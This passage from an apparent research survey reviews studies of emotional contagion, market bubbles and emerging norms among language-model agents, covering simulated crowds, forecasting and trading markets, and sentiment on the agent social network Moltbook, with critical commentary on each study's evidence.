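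A plateau of 22% in the crowd could arise without contagion if calm agents became alarmed on their own at 0.28 times the rate at which alarmed agents calmed down. Some alarm does arise this way, since agents in the lane were alarmed in 9% of appraisals when they could perceive no expressions. The evacuation prompt also mentions an alarm, which gives agents another reason to worry. Hiding expressions in the evacuation would show how much of the 22% came from other agents, but Durupinar hid them only in the lane.

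Durupinar also tried a version in which alarm spreads disproportionately faster once many agents have it. This didn't improve the fit, so there was no sign that alarm needs a critical mass to spread, as a minority does to overturn a convention. This is fairly weak evidence against a critical mass, since neither version fits the curve well.

### Anxious crowds and calm minorities

Whether an ambiguous alarm caused a panic depended heavily on neuroticism, the tendency to feel anxious or upset. Durupinar ran the evacuation with no agents already panicking, and told the agents that the alarm might be an emergency, a drill or a mistake. With average neuroticism at 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, agents were alarmed in 30% of appraisals and showed it in 4%. At 0.6, they were alarmed in 83% and showed it in 70%. At 0.9, the figures were 92% and 98%.

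Much of this could come from how each agent reacts individually. In a separate test, the model appraised the same description of alarmed neighbours for two personalities. It returned a valence of −0.60 and an arousal of 0.80 for the anxious one, and −0.20 and 0.37 for the stable one. Anxious agents may react just as readily to the alarm itself, so a crowd of them could panic without any contagion, each responding to the alarm rather than to its neighbours.

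Durupinar argues that the gradual build-up of alarm is evidence of contagion. In the middle group, the share of alarmed agents grew from 10% to 97% by halfway through the run. But every agent also reads its own rising arousal and worried notes at each appraisal, so its alarm could build up gradually without influence from its neighbours.

Calm agents slightly reduced alarm among the others, and reduced visible signs of it more. In a version with one agent in a panic, Durupinar replaced two or four of the 24 agents with calm, sociable ones, which called out reassurance in nearly every appraisal. Among the remaining agents, the share of appraisals with visible signs of alarm fell from 46% with no calm agents to 40% with two and 31% with four. The share in which they were alarmed fell from 77% to 75% with two and 69% with four.

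Durupinar suggests that the model gives more weight to alarming cues than to reassuring ones. But the reassurance may not have helped at all, because each calm agent also replaced one that might have screamed. Replacing some agents with silent, expressionless ones would separate the effect of reassurance from the effect of having fewer agents that might scream.

### How much the prompt and the model contributed

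The crowd's emotions come from role-play. The model is prompted to play one person in a moving crowd and describe how that person now feels, and the prompt lists the available gestures with notes on which ones express alarm. Given a nervous character and a description of people screaming, a language model will almost certainly write that the character is frightened. Durupinar concedes that "the existence of emotional contagion is not itself the finding", since each agent's prompt includes what its neighbours are doing.

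Durupinar claims that the pattern emerged, including how far alarm travels and which expressions spread it. "Emerged" seems fair in the strict sense, because no instruction or reward referred to the crowd as a whole. But the model was trained on many descriptions of panics, so the pattern may also be what Anagnou and Salge call an emulated regularity.

The experiments don't test whether a state like alarm affects unrelated decisions, such as setting a price or reviewing code, because the agents could only move around and express themselves. Durupinar also didn't measure whether an agent's reported valence matched any emotion vector inside the model.

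The statistical evidence for influence from one appraisal to the next is mixed. In the evacuation, alarm among an agent's neighbours predicted that at its next appraisal the agent's valence would be 0.030 lower and its arousal 0.026 higher. But some runs may have been more frightening than others, and alarm tended to grow with time. Either would make an agent and its neighbours more alarmed together without influence between them. When Durupinar compared agents only within the same run and allowed for the trend over time, both effects disappeared. These runs lasted less than a minute, which may be too short to detect a small effect.

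The same effects remained after applying these controls in a calm plaza with ten agents. Having alarmed neighbours predicted a fall in valence of 0.074 and a rise in arousal of 0.072. There were few cases, since agents had alarmed neighbours in only nine of the 20 runs. Still, the plaza is arguably the better test because nothing there was likely to frighten every agent at once.

The evidence that good moods spread was weaker. At a concert with one elated agent, having cheerful neighbours predicted a rise in an agent's valence at its next appraisal, but a slight fall in its arousal. The crowd's arousal still rose, probably because the concert setting was in every agent's prompt.

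The contagion also depended on the model. When Durupinar repeated the lane experiment with GPT-4o mini, no agent outside the original four became alarmed in any of 20 runs. The four showed alarm in only 3% of appraisals, compared with 98% for Gemini, so the others had almost nothing to react to. In single appraisals, GPT-4o mini gave a description of alarmed neighbours a valence of −0.49 and an arousal of 0.56, well inside the alarmed range. Agents running it might catch alarm quite easily, but the original four didn't sustain the panic Durupinar had assigned to them. Personality had little effect on the model's appraisals in most of these tests, which may be why the four anxious agents calmed down.

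### When a partner's need becomes one's own

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, trained reinforcement learners to keep their own energy at a healthy level. The learners started from random weights, so they had no prior exposure to text about panic or empathy. An agent's drive, D, measures how far its energy is from the healthy level, and its reward at each step is proportional to how much D has fallen.

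In the simplest version, one agent has food and can either eat it or pass it to a partner, which can only wait. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy drops to low with a 10% chance at each step. Drive is about 0.05 when energy is high and 3.0 when it is low. Yoshida and Man compared four conditions:

- The agent with the food knows and cares only about its own energy.
- It can also observe its partner's energy.
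- It can't observe its partner's energy, but half of its partner's drive counts towards its own: D = D_own + 0.5 × D_partner.
- It can observe its partner's energy, and the drives are linked.

Suppose the agent with the food has high energy and its partner has low energy. Passing the food cuts the partner's drive by about 2.9, so it cuts the linked drive by about 1.5. It also leaves the agent with a 10% chance of losing its own high energy, which raises its drive by 0.3 on average, so passing is clearly worthwhile. If the drives aren't linked, passing can only raise the agent's drive, whether or not the agent can see that its partner is hungry.

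Agents therefore learned to share only in the two linked conditions. Those that couldn't observe their partner's energy fed it indiscriminately, while those that could passed food more selectively. The same pattern held when the agent had to carry food along a corridor, and in an open field where an accident could immobilise either agent until its partner brought food. In the field, no agent with an unlinked drive learned to help, even though it had some reason to keep its partner healthy because it might need rescuing later.

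Yoshida and Man then hid each agent's energy level and let its partner see only an outward expression of it, five numbers computed by a fixed network. Both agents had the same network, so the agent with the food could learn to decode its own expressions and then apply the decoder to its partner's. In the corridor, both agents stayed alive for about 350 steps when the decoded state was only an observation, 2,147 when it fed into the agent's drive, and about 2,800 when it did both. Surprisingly, when an untrained decoder fed into the drive, the agents still survived for about 1,100 to 1,600 steps, so even a poor reading of the partner helped somewhat.

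Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, reproduced the main result with a small planner whose every step can be inspected. Helping stopped when Sanyal cut the link or fed it the wrong energy value for the partner. But when moving and staying alive used more energy, no link strength Sanyal tested led to a rescue.

These results are less surprising than they may sound, because linking the drives in effect rewards an agent for relieving its partner's hunger. Sanyal points out that in the planner, information about the partner can affect the agent's choices only through this link. Observation can be enough when the helper gets something in return. In the donor game, language-model agents gave resources away without linked drives, since a reputation for generosity could benefit them later.

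The link also differs from the crowd's contagion because the researchers built in the transfer of distress, and the agents learned only what to do about it. In a chain of such agents, one agent's hunger would affect only the next in line, because the formula includes the partner's own hunger but not its concern for anyone else. If each agent instead took on half of its neighbour's total drive, the effect would continue along the chain, halving at every step.

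On the other hand, the state that passes between these learners changes their reward and therefore what they learn, whereas an alarmed agent in Durupinar's crowd gains nothing by calming its neighbours.

### Moods in the majority

Xu and colleagues tested whether sadness spreads when groups of eight agents discuss controversial topics. Some agents had already been through the 15 rounds of sad news, and the rest had instructions to stay neutral. In groups that mixed model families, a single neutral agent among seven saddened ones picked up their mood in every dialogue. A single saddened agent among seven neutral ones had only a weak influence. This fits the results of *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha, 2026), where replies to negative posts on Moltbook mostly turned neutral.

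The scoring makes the contrast more convincing. Xu and colleagues counted the mood as having spread if at least one neutral agent showed its influence. A lone saddened agent had seven neutral agents it could influence, while seven saddened agents had only one. But each setting had just 14 to 17 dialogues, so even a result seen in every dialogue is compatible with a true rate of about 80%.

It's harder to tell what spread, because the researchers rated the emotion in what agents wrote and didn't test whether it changed any later decision. A neutral agent that reads seven gloomy contributions may adopt their tone for the same reason models repeat a majority's wrong answer. More saddened agents also meant more gloomy text to read, so the experiment can't show whether one agent that wrote seven times as much would have had the same effect.

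Xu and colleagues also assigned roles to the model families. Kimi, Grok, Qwen and DeepSeek models often started or amplified a mood. Kimi and OpenAI models easily absorbed one when they were in the minority. Gemini and GLM models blocked moods almost completely, as did Grok models instructed to stay neutral. A developer could in principle use the blocking models as firewalls, but the evidence for these roles is thin. If the eight families took turns as the lone neutral agent, each did so only about twice per setting.

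The firewall role is also hard to reconcile with the main result. If every lone neutral agent in the mixed groups caught the mood, then Gemini and GLM models either were never the lone neutral agent or failed to resist the mood when they were. Their apparent resistance may come mostly from dialogues with a neutral majority, where resisting is easier.

The settings in which mood spread most also produced the most biased statements. With one saddened agent, evaluators found bias in about a third of dialogues. Xu and colleagues compare this to how people become more susceptible to bias when they are emotional. But the comparison covers only four settings, and seven agents that have read sad news have more chances to say something biased than one does, whether or not they affect the neutral agent.

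## Bubbles and herding in markets of AI traders

Traders can influence each other without expressing any emotion, because their orders move a price they all see. People still describe markets as nervous or euphoric. In 1936 the economist John Maynard Keynes wrote that many investments depend on "animal spirits", a spontaneous urge to act, more than on careful calculation. The phrase now often refers to waves of optimism that push an asset's price far above its worth, creating a bubble that usually ends in a crash.

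*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that some language-model agents already trade with real money. Researchers have used simulated markets to test whether groups of such agents produce bubbles, but a bubble alone doesn't show that the agents share a mood.

### When a price depends on its own forecast

In one standard laboratory market, participants only forecast prices. Each one advises a pension fund, which buys more of the asset when the forecast is higher. The price in each period is:

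price = (average forecast of the next price + dividend) / (1 + interest rate)

The fundamental value is the price that future dividends justify, which here is the average dividend divided by the interest rate. With an average dividend of 3 and an interest rate of 5%, it is 3/0.05 = 60. If everyone expects the next price to be 60, the current price is (60 + 3)/1.05 = 60.

If everyone expects 80, the price is (80 + 3)/1.05, or about 79. The asset is then overpriced by almost a third, but a participant that keeps forecasting 80 is wrong by less than 1 and earns 1,276 of a possible 1,300 points per period. One that forecasts 60 is wrong by 19, and any error of 7 or more earns nothing. As in the naming game, the best choice depends mostly on what the others choose.

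Overpricing fades if participants expect the latest price to continue, because the gap above 60 shrinks by about 5% each period. It can grow if they extrapolate from recent price changes. If each participant's forecast is the latest known price plus g times the latest change, small disturbances die out when g is below 1.05 and grow when it is above.

Participants must forecast two periods beyond the latest price they know, so continuing the trend in a straight line means g is 2. After prices of 62 and 64, they forecast 68, which produces a price of about 68. The next six prices are roughly 74, 86, 107, 145, 214 and 337.

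The same rule can produce the crash, though nothing in it represents optimism or fear. The program rejects forecasts above 1,000, so the price can't exceed (1,000 + 3)/1.05, or about 955. Once the price stops rising, participants expect no further rise, so it drops, and they extrapolate the drop.

### Fifteen models in the forecasting market

Cars Hommes and colleagues ran this market with people in 2008. *Machine Spirits* (Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 15 language models. In the basic version, six copies of one model forecast prices for 50 periods. Each agent receives the average dividend, the interest rate and past prices, but not the formula or the other agents' forecasts, and the agents can't communicate.

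The researchers say a bubble occurs when the price stays above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods. The table compares some of the models with people, and its last two columns cover only runs with a bubble.

| Forecasters | Runs with a bubble | Average peak price | Periods to reach the peak | Periods to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMO-Think | 17 of 17 | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
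| Qwen3-14B | 20 of 20 | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3-mini | 6 of 6 | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| o3 | 6 of 6 | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| People | 5 of 6 | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 of 15 | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0 of 6 | 61 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0 of 6 | 60 | – | – |

OLMO-Think's average peak price exceeded the fundamental value by 14.9 times that value. This was almost the highest price the program allowed, so the limit on forecasts probably determined how high these bubbles went.

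Ten of the 15 models never formed a bubble. Three of them, GPT-5 Mini and two versions of Gemini Flash, kept the price at or very near 60. The other seven, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o Mini, mostly made biased forecasts without pushing the price very far.

Perfectly accurate forecasters could also sustain a bubble if the price's gap above 60 grew by exactly 5% per period and everyone expected that. In most of the bubbles that models formed, the gap grew significantly faster, which suggests extrapolation. The exception was o3, with significantly faster growth in only 17% of its bubbles.

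Saxena and colleagues suggest that bubbles come from models of middling ability that extrapolate aggressively. Such models can fit an accelerating trend, whereas the most capable ones tend to forecast the fundamental value. This pattern is rough because it rests on only 15 models, but two experiments on Qwen3-14B provide stronger evidence about extrapolation. The model formed a bubble in all 20 runs with step-by-step reasoning on and in none of the 40 runs with it off. When the researchers left reasoning off but told the model to consider quadratic and exponential trends, bubbles returned in 52% of runs.

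These bubbles therefore came from more calculation, not less, which is almost the opposite of what Keynes had in mind.

Prior knowledge of the human experiment probably doesn't explain the bubbles. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash could identify the experiment from its instructions but formed no bubbles when trading against copies of themselves. Qwen3-14B, whose bubbles were most like those of people, showed no sign of recognising the experiment.

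### A steady model in unsteady company

Mixing models made the outcome much harder to predict. The researchers ran a market with the same six different models 50 times. Two of the models always formed bubbles when they traded only with copies of themselves, and the other four never did. About half of the mixed runs had a bubble. In 12% of the mixed runs, the first 25 periods were relatively calm and the large price swings came later.

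The steadiest models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, must have changed their behaviour. If they had kept forecasting 60, the price could not have passed roughly 655, even if the other four had all forecast the maximum, but prices went well above that.

To see how GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash adapted, the researchers placed each model with five Qwen3-14B agents. Both models began by forecasting 60 and then switched to following the trend. GPT-5 Mini switched gradually, by blending the fundamental value with the trend. Gemini 3 Flash soon began predicting the other agents' forecasts and based its own on them.

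| Sixth agent, alongside five Qwen3-14B agents | Its average earnings per period | Periods to reach the peak | Periods to fall by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 536 | 6.1 | 5.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 320 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| Another Qwen3-14B | – | 6.6 | 8.6 |

Gemini 3 Flash earned more than the Qwen agents around it, which averaged 388, but made the bubbles sharper. GPT-5 Mini earned less and slowed the bubbles down. Both switches were sensible, since an agent that forecasts 60 earns nothing when the price is several hundred.

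A developer who tested Gemini 3 Flash only with its own copies would conclude that it stabilises prices, and would miss a disposition that appears only when it trades with certain other agents, such as trend-followers. This disposition needn't be a mood, because agents that maximise their score have good reason to behave this way.

### Why other markets were calmer

An earlier study, *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It had agents actually buy and sell shares. Each of 20 copies of a model starts with 4 shares and 100 units of cash. Each period, a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. After 30 periods, the program buys back every share for 14, which is also the fundamental value (the average dividend of 0.7 divided by the interest rate of 0.05).

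Prices in markets of Claude 3.5 Sonnet or GPT-4o agents typically differed from 14 by less than 1. Prices in markets of GPT-3.5 agents, the worst of the six models, were typically off by about 5. In 19 markets of people, the average price was typically off by about 21. Three other markets mixed all six models. Prices stayed near 14 in two of them, and the third had a clear bubble that was smaller than those people usually produce.

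The trading market's design explains part of the difference from the forecasting market. A share pays only 14 at the end, so an agent that buys one for 30 loses money unless dividends or a later buyer make up the difference. Agents in the trading market also can't spend more cash than they have. In the forecasting market, an agent loses nothing by correctly predicting a price of 900, and no final payment ties the price to the fundamental value.

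But design can't explain everything. Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, tested 14 models in almost the same market and found some large bubbles. The prompt states that the share is always worth exactly 14, yet prices were typically off by more than 10 in markets of GPT-4o Mini or Llama 3.1 70B. In markets of DeepSeek V3 or the newer Llama 3.3 70B, prices were almost exactly right.

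The same model can also behave very differently across studies. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's typical error was about 0.7 in Henning's markets and 4.3 in Ouyang and Sui's. The markets differed in length, and the studies may have averaged their runs differently, but prompt wording probably mattered too. GPT-4o Mini produced some of the worst bubbles in the trading market and none in the forecasting market. It therefore makes little sense to call a model bubble-prone without specifying the market and prompt.

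### Following the crowd

Herding is one way a bubble can form. A trader herds when it has private information that an asset is worthless but buys it anyway because several others are buying. This can be reasonable, because the earlier buyers may have had good information.

In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025), Federal Reserve System economists Hansen and Lee had language models take part in a trading experiment originally run on financial professionals. The agents relied on their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for the professionals, according to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026). Information cascades, in which traders disregard their private information, appeared in 0% to 9% of the agents' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'.

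When Hansen and Lee explicitly guided agents to maximise profit, they could induce them to herd when herding was profitable. But the agents still missed most of these opportunities and made more unprofitable cascade trades than before.

This is compatible with the bubbles in the forecasting market, where agents have no private information to ignore. They see only a price, and their earnings depend on how well they predict the group's average forecast, so a bubble can form without the kind of herding that Hansen and Lee measured. Agents may also trade alike because they share a model. The reason may matter little for financial stability, since a market in which everyone sells at once is in trouble whether or not selling made sense for each trader.

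### Optimism on a trading forum

None of these markets let agents talk to each other. *TwinMarket* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) added a forum. In its main simulation, 100 GPT-4o agents trade ten stock indexes over five simulated months. They also read news, write posts and vote on each other's posts. The program mainly shows each agent popular posts by agents that trade similarly.

Every day, each agent updates its beliefs about the economy, share valuations, the market trend, the mood of other investors and its own ability. GPT-4o scores how positive these five beliefs are. The average score rose and fell with the price index. The researchers describe a self-fulfilling prophecy in which optimistic agents buy, prices rise and the rise confirms their optimism, until prices no longer reflect fundamentals and collapse. A version with 1,000 agents followed much the same overall trend as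 the real index.

The feedback is plausible, but the matching curves don't show that optimism moved prices. The agents could see prices, so their beliefs would follow the index even if they had no effect on prices. The researchers also wrote human biases into the agents' profiles, based on data from a Chinese investment site. One profile describes an investor who quickly sells shares that have gained more than 10% and often buys more of those that have fallen.

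In another test, the researchers replaced some of the news with alarming rumours and sent the day's top items to the best-connected agents. Agents' valuations were 27.5% lower than in the normal market, and prices fell sharply. The ratio of sales to purchases doubled from 0.495 to 0.997, meaning that agents sold about as often as they bought. The researchers call this panic-driven selling, which overstates the change.

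The rumours also gave agents a factual reason to sell, so the selling needn't reflect a mood. Yang and colleagues don't report a version without the forum, so it isn't clear how much conversation contributed. In the forecasting market, agents produced a much larger bubble without any conversation.

### Does a bubble need a mood?

A simple extrapolation rule can produce a bubble, so a price chart can't show whether the agents had anything like a mood. Saxena and colleagues define "machine spirits" as departures from rational expectations that come from a model's architecture, training data and reasoning limits, not from emotion.

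The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Ouyang and Sui. Agents in their markets clearly extrapolated from past price changes. For every percentage point the price rose in the latest period, agents expected about 0.4 points more growth over the next ten periods, after controls for round and simulation. Older price changes mattered less.

The researchers also had DeepSeek score the agents' written plans and insights from 0 to 1 on 20 themes, and compared periods when the price was above 14 with other periods. When the price was above 14, the score for knowingly riding a bubble was about 0.2 higher and the score for following momentum was 0.18 higher. The herding score was at most 0.014 higher. The score for narrative tone, the theme closest to mood, was 0.07 higher in the plans and 0.03 lower in the insights. These notes read much more like deliberate speculation than shared excitement.

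Calm notes don't rule out an affect-like state, however, as the steering experiments on Claude showed. Ren and colleagues also warn that a trading agent's stated reasoning can differ from the process that produced its trade.

Ouyang and Sui then changed the prompts of every agent in a market. The average price appears to have been 16.96 with the ordinary prompt. Telling agents to chase momentum raised it to 22.28, and telling them to believe in a "new era" raised it to 22.53. Encouraging them to herd made almost no difference. An instruction to be optimistic can therefore inflate prices, but agents' notes contained almost no "new era" thinking when the prompt didn't ask for it.

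Mood and extrapolation could both contribute to a bubble, because mood could change an agent's forecasting rule. After a run of gains, a cheerful agent might project the latest price change forward at twice its size, while a calm agent would project it at its actual size. Under the simple rule above, that difference is enough to turn a disturbance that would die out into a bubble. To detect this effect, researchers would have to hold the price history fixed and vary only the agent's state.

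An experiment could have some agents read cheerful text unrelated to markets and others read neutral text, then have both groups forecast from the same chart. If the cheerful group extrapolated more, affect would be a possible cause of bubbles. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* describes a similar test with single advisers and reports that cues irrelevant to payoffs change the investments that language models recommend. Its design adapts experiments by Camelia Kuhnen and Brian Knutson, who used emotional pictures to influence people's financial choices. The study doesn't put its advisers in a market together, so it can't show whether such an effect would spread or move a price.

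A more direct test would track emotion vectors while a bubble forms and then steer them. If adding a "calm" vector lowered the agents' forecasts from the same price history, but adding an unrelated vector of equal strength did not, then the agents' state would be contributing to the bubble. To call that state a collective mood, researchers would also have to show that it persists after the price history is gone and spreads through messages that don't mention the market.

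None of these market studies made such measurements. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* also points out that no experiment has tested whether agents herd more when a market is under stress, as frightened traders might. Qwen3-14B would be a convenient starting point because it reliably forms bubbles and its weights are public, so researchers can read and change its activations while it forecasts.

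## Norms and sentiment in open-ended agent societies

In the market experiments and the naming game, every agent had a task and a way to score. Agents on a social network or in a simulated town have no assigned game, so these settings can help show whether conventions, enforcement and contagion appear when researchers haven't arranged the conditions for them.

### A social network for agents

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a social network for AI agents. It works much like Reddit, with agents writing posts, commenting, voting and setting up communities on particular topics. People can read the site but not post on it.

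It isn't clear how much of the activity is the agents' own, because people set up the agents and can influence what they write through instructions. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang et al., 2026) cites work by Ning Li that used the timing of posts to separate human-influenced activity from autonomous activity. Many of the phenomena that went viral turned out to have been started by people, so a single startling post is poor evidence of what agents do by themselves. Averages over millions of posts are less sensitive to a few staged posts, but they still partly reflect what owners told their agents to write about.

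Activity on Moltbook is also very uneven. Li, Li and Zhou (2026) collected 1.8 million comments from the site's first two weeks for *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, and three accounts wrote about a quarter of them. In the first month, according to Feng and colleagues, nearly two thirds of posts got no comments, and only 2.9% of the links between agents were mutual. Agents in the naming game needed perhaps 30 interactions each to reach a consensus, but few agents on Moltbook are likely to have had such sustained exchanges.

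### Does negativity spread through replies?

Ben Chaabane and colleagues analysed almost 2.9 million posts and 1.5 million comments from late January to early May 2026. A classifier labelled each text as negative, neutral or positive. It agreed with human labels on 84% of 300 test texts.

Negative posts drew 1.54 comments on average, 3.6 times as many as neutral posts, which drew 0.43. Automated posts may explain part of this gap. Feng and colleagues found that 57% of posts in the first month were commands for a token-trading scheme called mbc-20, written in a fixed machine-readable format. If the classifier labels such posts neutral and agents ignore them, they lower the average for neutral posts. But positive posts drew even fewer comments, at 0.38, and are unlikely to include many of these commands, so negative posts probably do attract more attention.

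The replies were less negative than the posts that attracted them:

| Tone of the reply | To negative texts | To neutral texts | To positive texts | To negative texts, with all reply labels shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 29.67% | 17.37% | 11.34% | 19.56% |
| Neutral | 53.36% | 55.64% | 43.58% | 53.74% |
| Positive | 16.97% | 27.00% | 45.08% | 26.70% |

Agents reply neutrally to negative texts about as often as they reply neutrally to anything, which makes Ben Chaabane and colleagues' conclusion that agents neutralise negativity less convincing. The last column gives the replies to negative texts that would be expected if the tone of the original made no difference, and the share of neutral replies is almost the same as in the real data. Negative replies, however, are about ten percentage points more common than expected, and positive replies are about ten points less common.

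Some negativity therefore seems to carry over from posts to replies, although a shared topic could explain this without any contagion. A post about a broken tool is likely to get complaints from other agents that have had trouble with the same tool. Very active accounts also contribute, since removing the most active 10% of agents lowered the share of negative replies to negative texts from 29.67% to 23.46%.

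### A rough estimate of how negativity dies out

The same figures give a rough idea of how far negativity travels within a thread. If a negative post draws 1.54 comments and about 30% of them are negative, it leads to:

1.54 × 0.30 ≈ 0.46 negative comments

That is less than half a negative comment per negative post, so the negativity shrinks at each step. By contrast, each alarmed agent in Durupinar's simulated evacuation would have alarmed about 1.4 others in an otherwise calm crowd.

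Later steps are smaller still. Only 189,441 of the 1,479,965 comments reply to another comment, an average of 0.13 replies per comment. At that rate, a negative comment leads to about 0.04 further negative comments. Even if negative comments drew 3.6 times as many replies as the average comment, each would lead to about 0.14.

Many of these negative comments would have appeared anyway. At the overall rate of 19.56%, 0.30 of the 1.54 comments would be negative. The post's tone could account for the other 0.16, or about one extra negative comment for every six negative posts.

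The estimate depends heavily on which archive the comment count comes from. Li and colleagues counted 6.33 comments per post, perhaps because their data end the day before the largest surge of token commands and exclude posts repeated more than 1,000 times. At that rate, a negative post would lead to nearly two negative comments. Negativity would still fade as long as comments rarely draw replies.

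A bigger problem is that the estimate covers only replies. An agent could read a gloomy post without replying and then post something gloomy in another community, which would be closer to a spreading mood than a negative reply is.

### Bad days

Ben Chaabane and colleagues also tested whether negativity lasts from day to day, scoring negative posts −1, neutral posts 0 and positive posts +1. The average over the whole period was 0.011. On the worst tenth of days it was −0.079, and three days later it was still −0.071. They count this as partial support for the idea that sentiment recovers quickly, but caution that the period after the worst day was short. Since the score had moved less than a tenth of the way back to the overall average, this looks more like a lasting low, although a change in topics or in which agents were active could also have caused it.

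Another test compared the average tone of posts with that of comments. The correlation was 0.550 on the same day and 0.540 between one day's posts and the next day's comments. The researchers expected contagion to make the next-day correlation stronger. Because it wasn't, they infer that agents respond mainly to the immediate conversation. But a mood that lasted several days would also produce two similar correlations, so these results don't show whether Moltbook had a collective mood.

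### Why studies of emotion disagree

Feng and colleagues had a language model label the emotions in posts and comments from Moltbook and Reddit. Human writing was more often neutral, while agents expressed more joy and trust. Anger was much more common among people, especially in comments.

In *Modeling Emotional Dynamics in Agent-to-Agent Interactions on Moltbook*, Hasan and Shahid (2026) used a classifier with 27 emotion labels and a neutral label. Neutral was by far the most common. Joy, curiosity and approval appeared moderately often, and anger, fear and disgust were rare.

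These findings can both be true, although one makes agents seem more emotional than people and the other makes them seem flat. Feng and colleagues compared agents with people, whereas Hasan and Shahid counted labels on Moltbook alone. Most posts by agents could be neutral even if the share of neutral posts is higher on Reddit.

The choice of classifier also makes a large difference. Ben chaabane and colleagues tested four on the same 300 texts, and their accuracy ranged from 39% to 84%. Hasan and Shahid had to translate comments into English before labelling them, and analysed only about a third of their 3.1 million comments, partly because of limits on the translation service.

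Hasan and Shahid then compared the emotions in agents' biographies, posts and comments. Among the agents they could classify, the largest group, which they call "stimulus-driven", wrote comments whose emotions were close to those of the posts and far from those of the biographies. But if most posts and comments are neutral, their emotions will be close whether or not one influences the other. Many agents couldn't be classified because they had no biography, no posts or no comments.

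### Hostility is rarer but more catching

Feng and colleagues looked separately at conflict, which they define as open antagonism towards another agent. Agents' posts contained about as much conflict as people's posts, but agents' comments contained much less than people's comments. Most hostile comments got no reply, and when agents did reply, their replies were usually neutral.

Yet hostility at the start of a thread predicted more of it later. After a hostile post, 13.7% of comments were hostile, compared with 3.6% after other posts. After a hostile first comment, the share was 25.9%, compared with 11.1% after other first comments. Both relative increases were larger than the one for negative sentiment, perhaps because an agent has more reason to respond in kind to an insult than to a complaint.

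Feng and colleagues call this contagion, but some topics are more likely to provoke arguments, and they didn't compare threads on the same topic. Even if it is contagion, it probably doesn't sustain itself. Their data contain about three comments per post, so if hostile posts draw an average number of comments, each leads to roughly 0.4 hostile ones.

Nor does any of this work test whether an agent's later decisions changed, as they would if it had caught a mood.

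### Local templates and complaints about spam

Feng and colleagues looked for norms in 189 communities with at least 100 posts each. They grouped similar posts within each community and used a language model to judge whether each group followed a clear norm. The model found at least one such group in 130 communities (69%).

"Norm" is too strong a word for many of these patterns. A group of similar posts may come from one busy account or from many agents running the same script. The token commands are an extreme case. On February 9 alone, agents published 356,389 of them, 96% of that day's posts. The researchers used these commands to check the language model's judgments, and it identified them almost perfectly. But recognising a fixed format is much easier than telling whether agents expect each other to follow a rule.

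The agents' reactions to the commands are better evidence. Feng and colleagues found 886 posts that discussed the token scheme in communities set up for other purposes. About a third were complaints, and most of these objected directly to the spam. Complaints appeared in 21 of the 30 communities that received the commands and discussed them, and in 30 of the 60 that discussed the commands without receiving any.

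These agents publicly objected to others' behaviour without a researcher telling them to, which is closer to Bicchieri's idea of a social norm than anything in the naming game. But complaints about spam are very common in human writing, so this could well be what Anagnou and Salge call an emulated regularity. There is also no sign that complaints affected the accounts responsible, and an account that runs a script to collect tokens loses nothing from a critical post.

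Feng and colleagues also cite *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) by Md Motaleb Hossen Manik and Ge Wang, which found that posts containing instructions an agent could carry out were significantly more likely than others to draw replies warning against unsafe behaviour. Language models often give people the same kind of warning, so the agents may have had this habit before they joined Moltbook. To show that the community maintains it, researchers would have to find that agents warn others more after receiving or reading warnings, or stop posting risky instructions once others object.

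### Do agents adapt to the network?

Li and colleagues tested directly whether taking part in Moltbook changes agents. They converted each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning, so that posts on similar subjects have similar lists, and made three comparisons.

Agents with at least ten posts were as likely to move away from the average Moltbook post as towards it between the earlier and later halves of their posts. The most active agents changed least.

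The researchers also checked whether agents learn from votes. If they did, an agent's next posts should resemble its recent successes more than its recent failures. The researchers divided each agent's posts into consecutive blocks, such as blocks of ten, and found no such pattern. Shuffling the scores gave nearly identical results.

After an agent commented on another agent's post, its own posts were no more similar to that post than its earlier ones had been.

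This seems to conflict with a result in *MoltNet*. Of 9,214 agents, 71% wrote posts less similar to their stated interests after their most popular post than before it. Feng and colleagues attribute this change to the reward, but agents in their data also generally drifted away from their stated interests over the first week. The study had no comparison to account for the passage of time, so popularity may have had nothing to do with the change. Li and colleagues had such a comparison in the shuffled scores, so their result is more convincing.

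Li and colleagues also published 45 posts asking agents to recommend influential users or notable posts. Only 15 got any comments, and only one got recommendations that referred to real accounts or posts. The agents that attracted the most attention also changed from day to day. They conclude that Moltbook has no shared memory from which a consensus could form.

Their measures capture the subject and wording of posts better than conduct. An agent could write about cooking throughout the study and still learn not to advertise in a particular community. The study is good evidence against a general tendency for agents to conform to the group, but it covers less than two weeks and provides little evidence about specific local rules.

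Chirper.ai, an older social network for language-model agents, provides a longer record. Over a year, about 32,000 agents tended to form ties with like-minded agents, and some posted toxic content. But the connected agents may have been alike from the start rather than becoming alike through influence. Li and colleagues list Chirper.ai as having no memory for individual agents, which would leave them little ability to influence each other over time.

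### Five simulated towns

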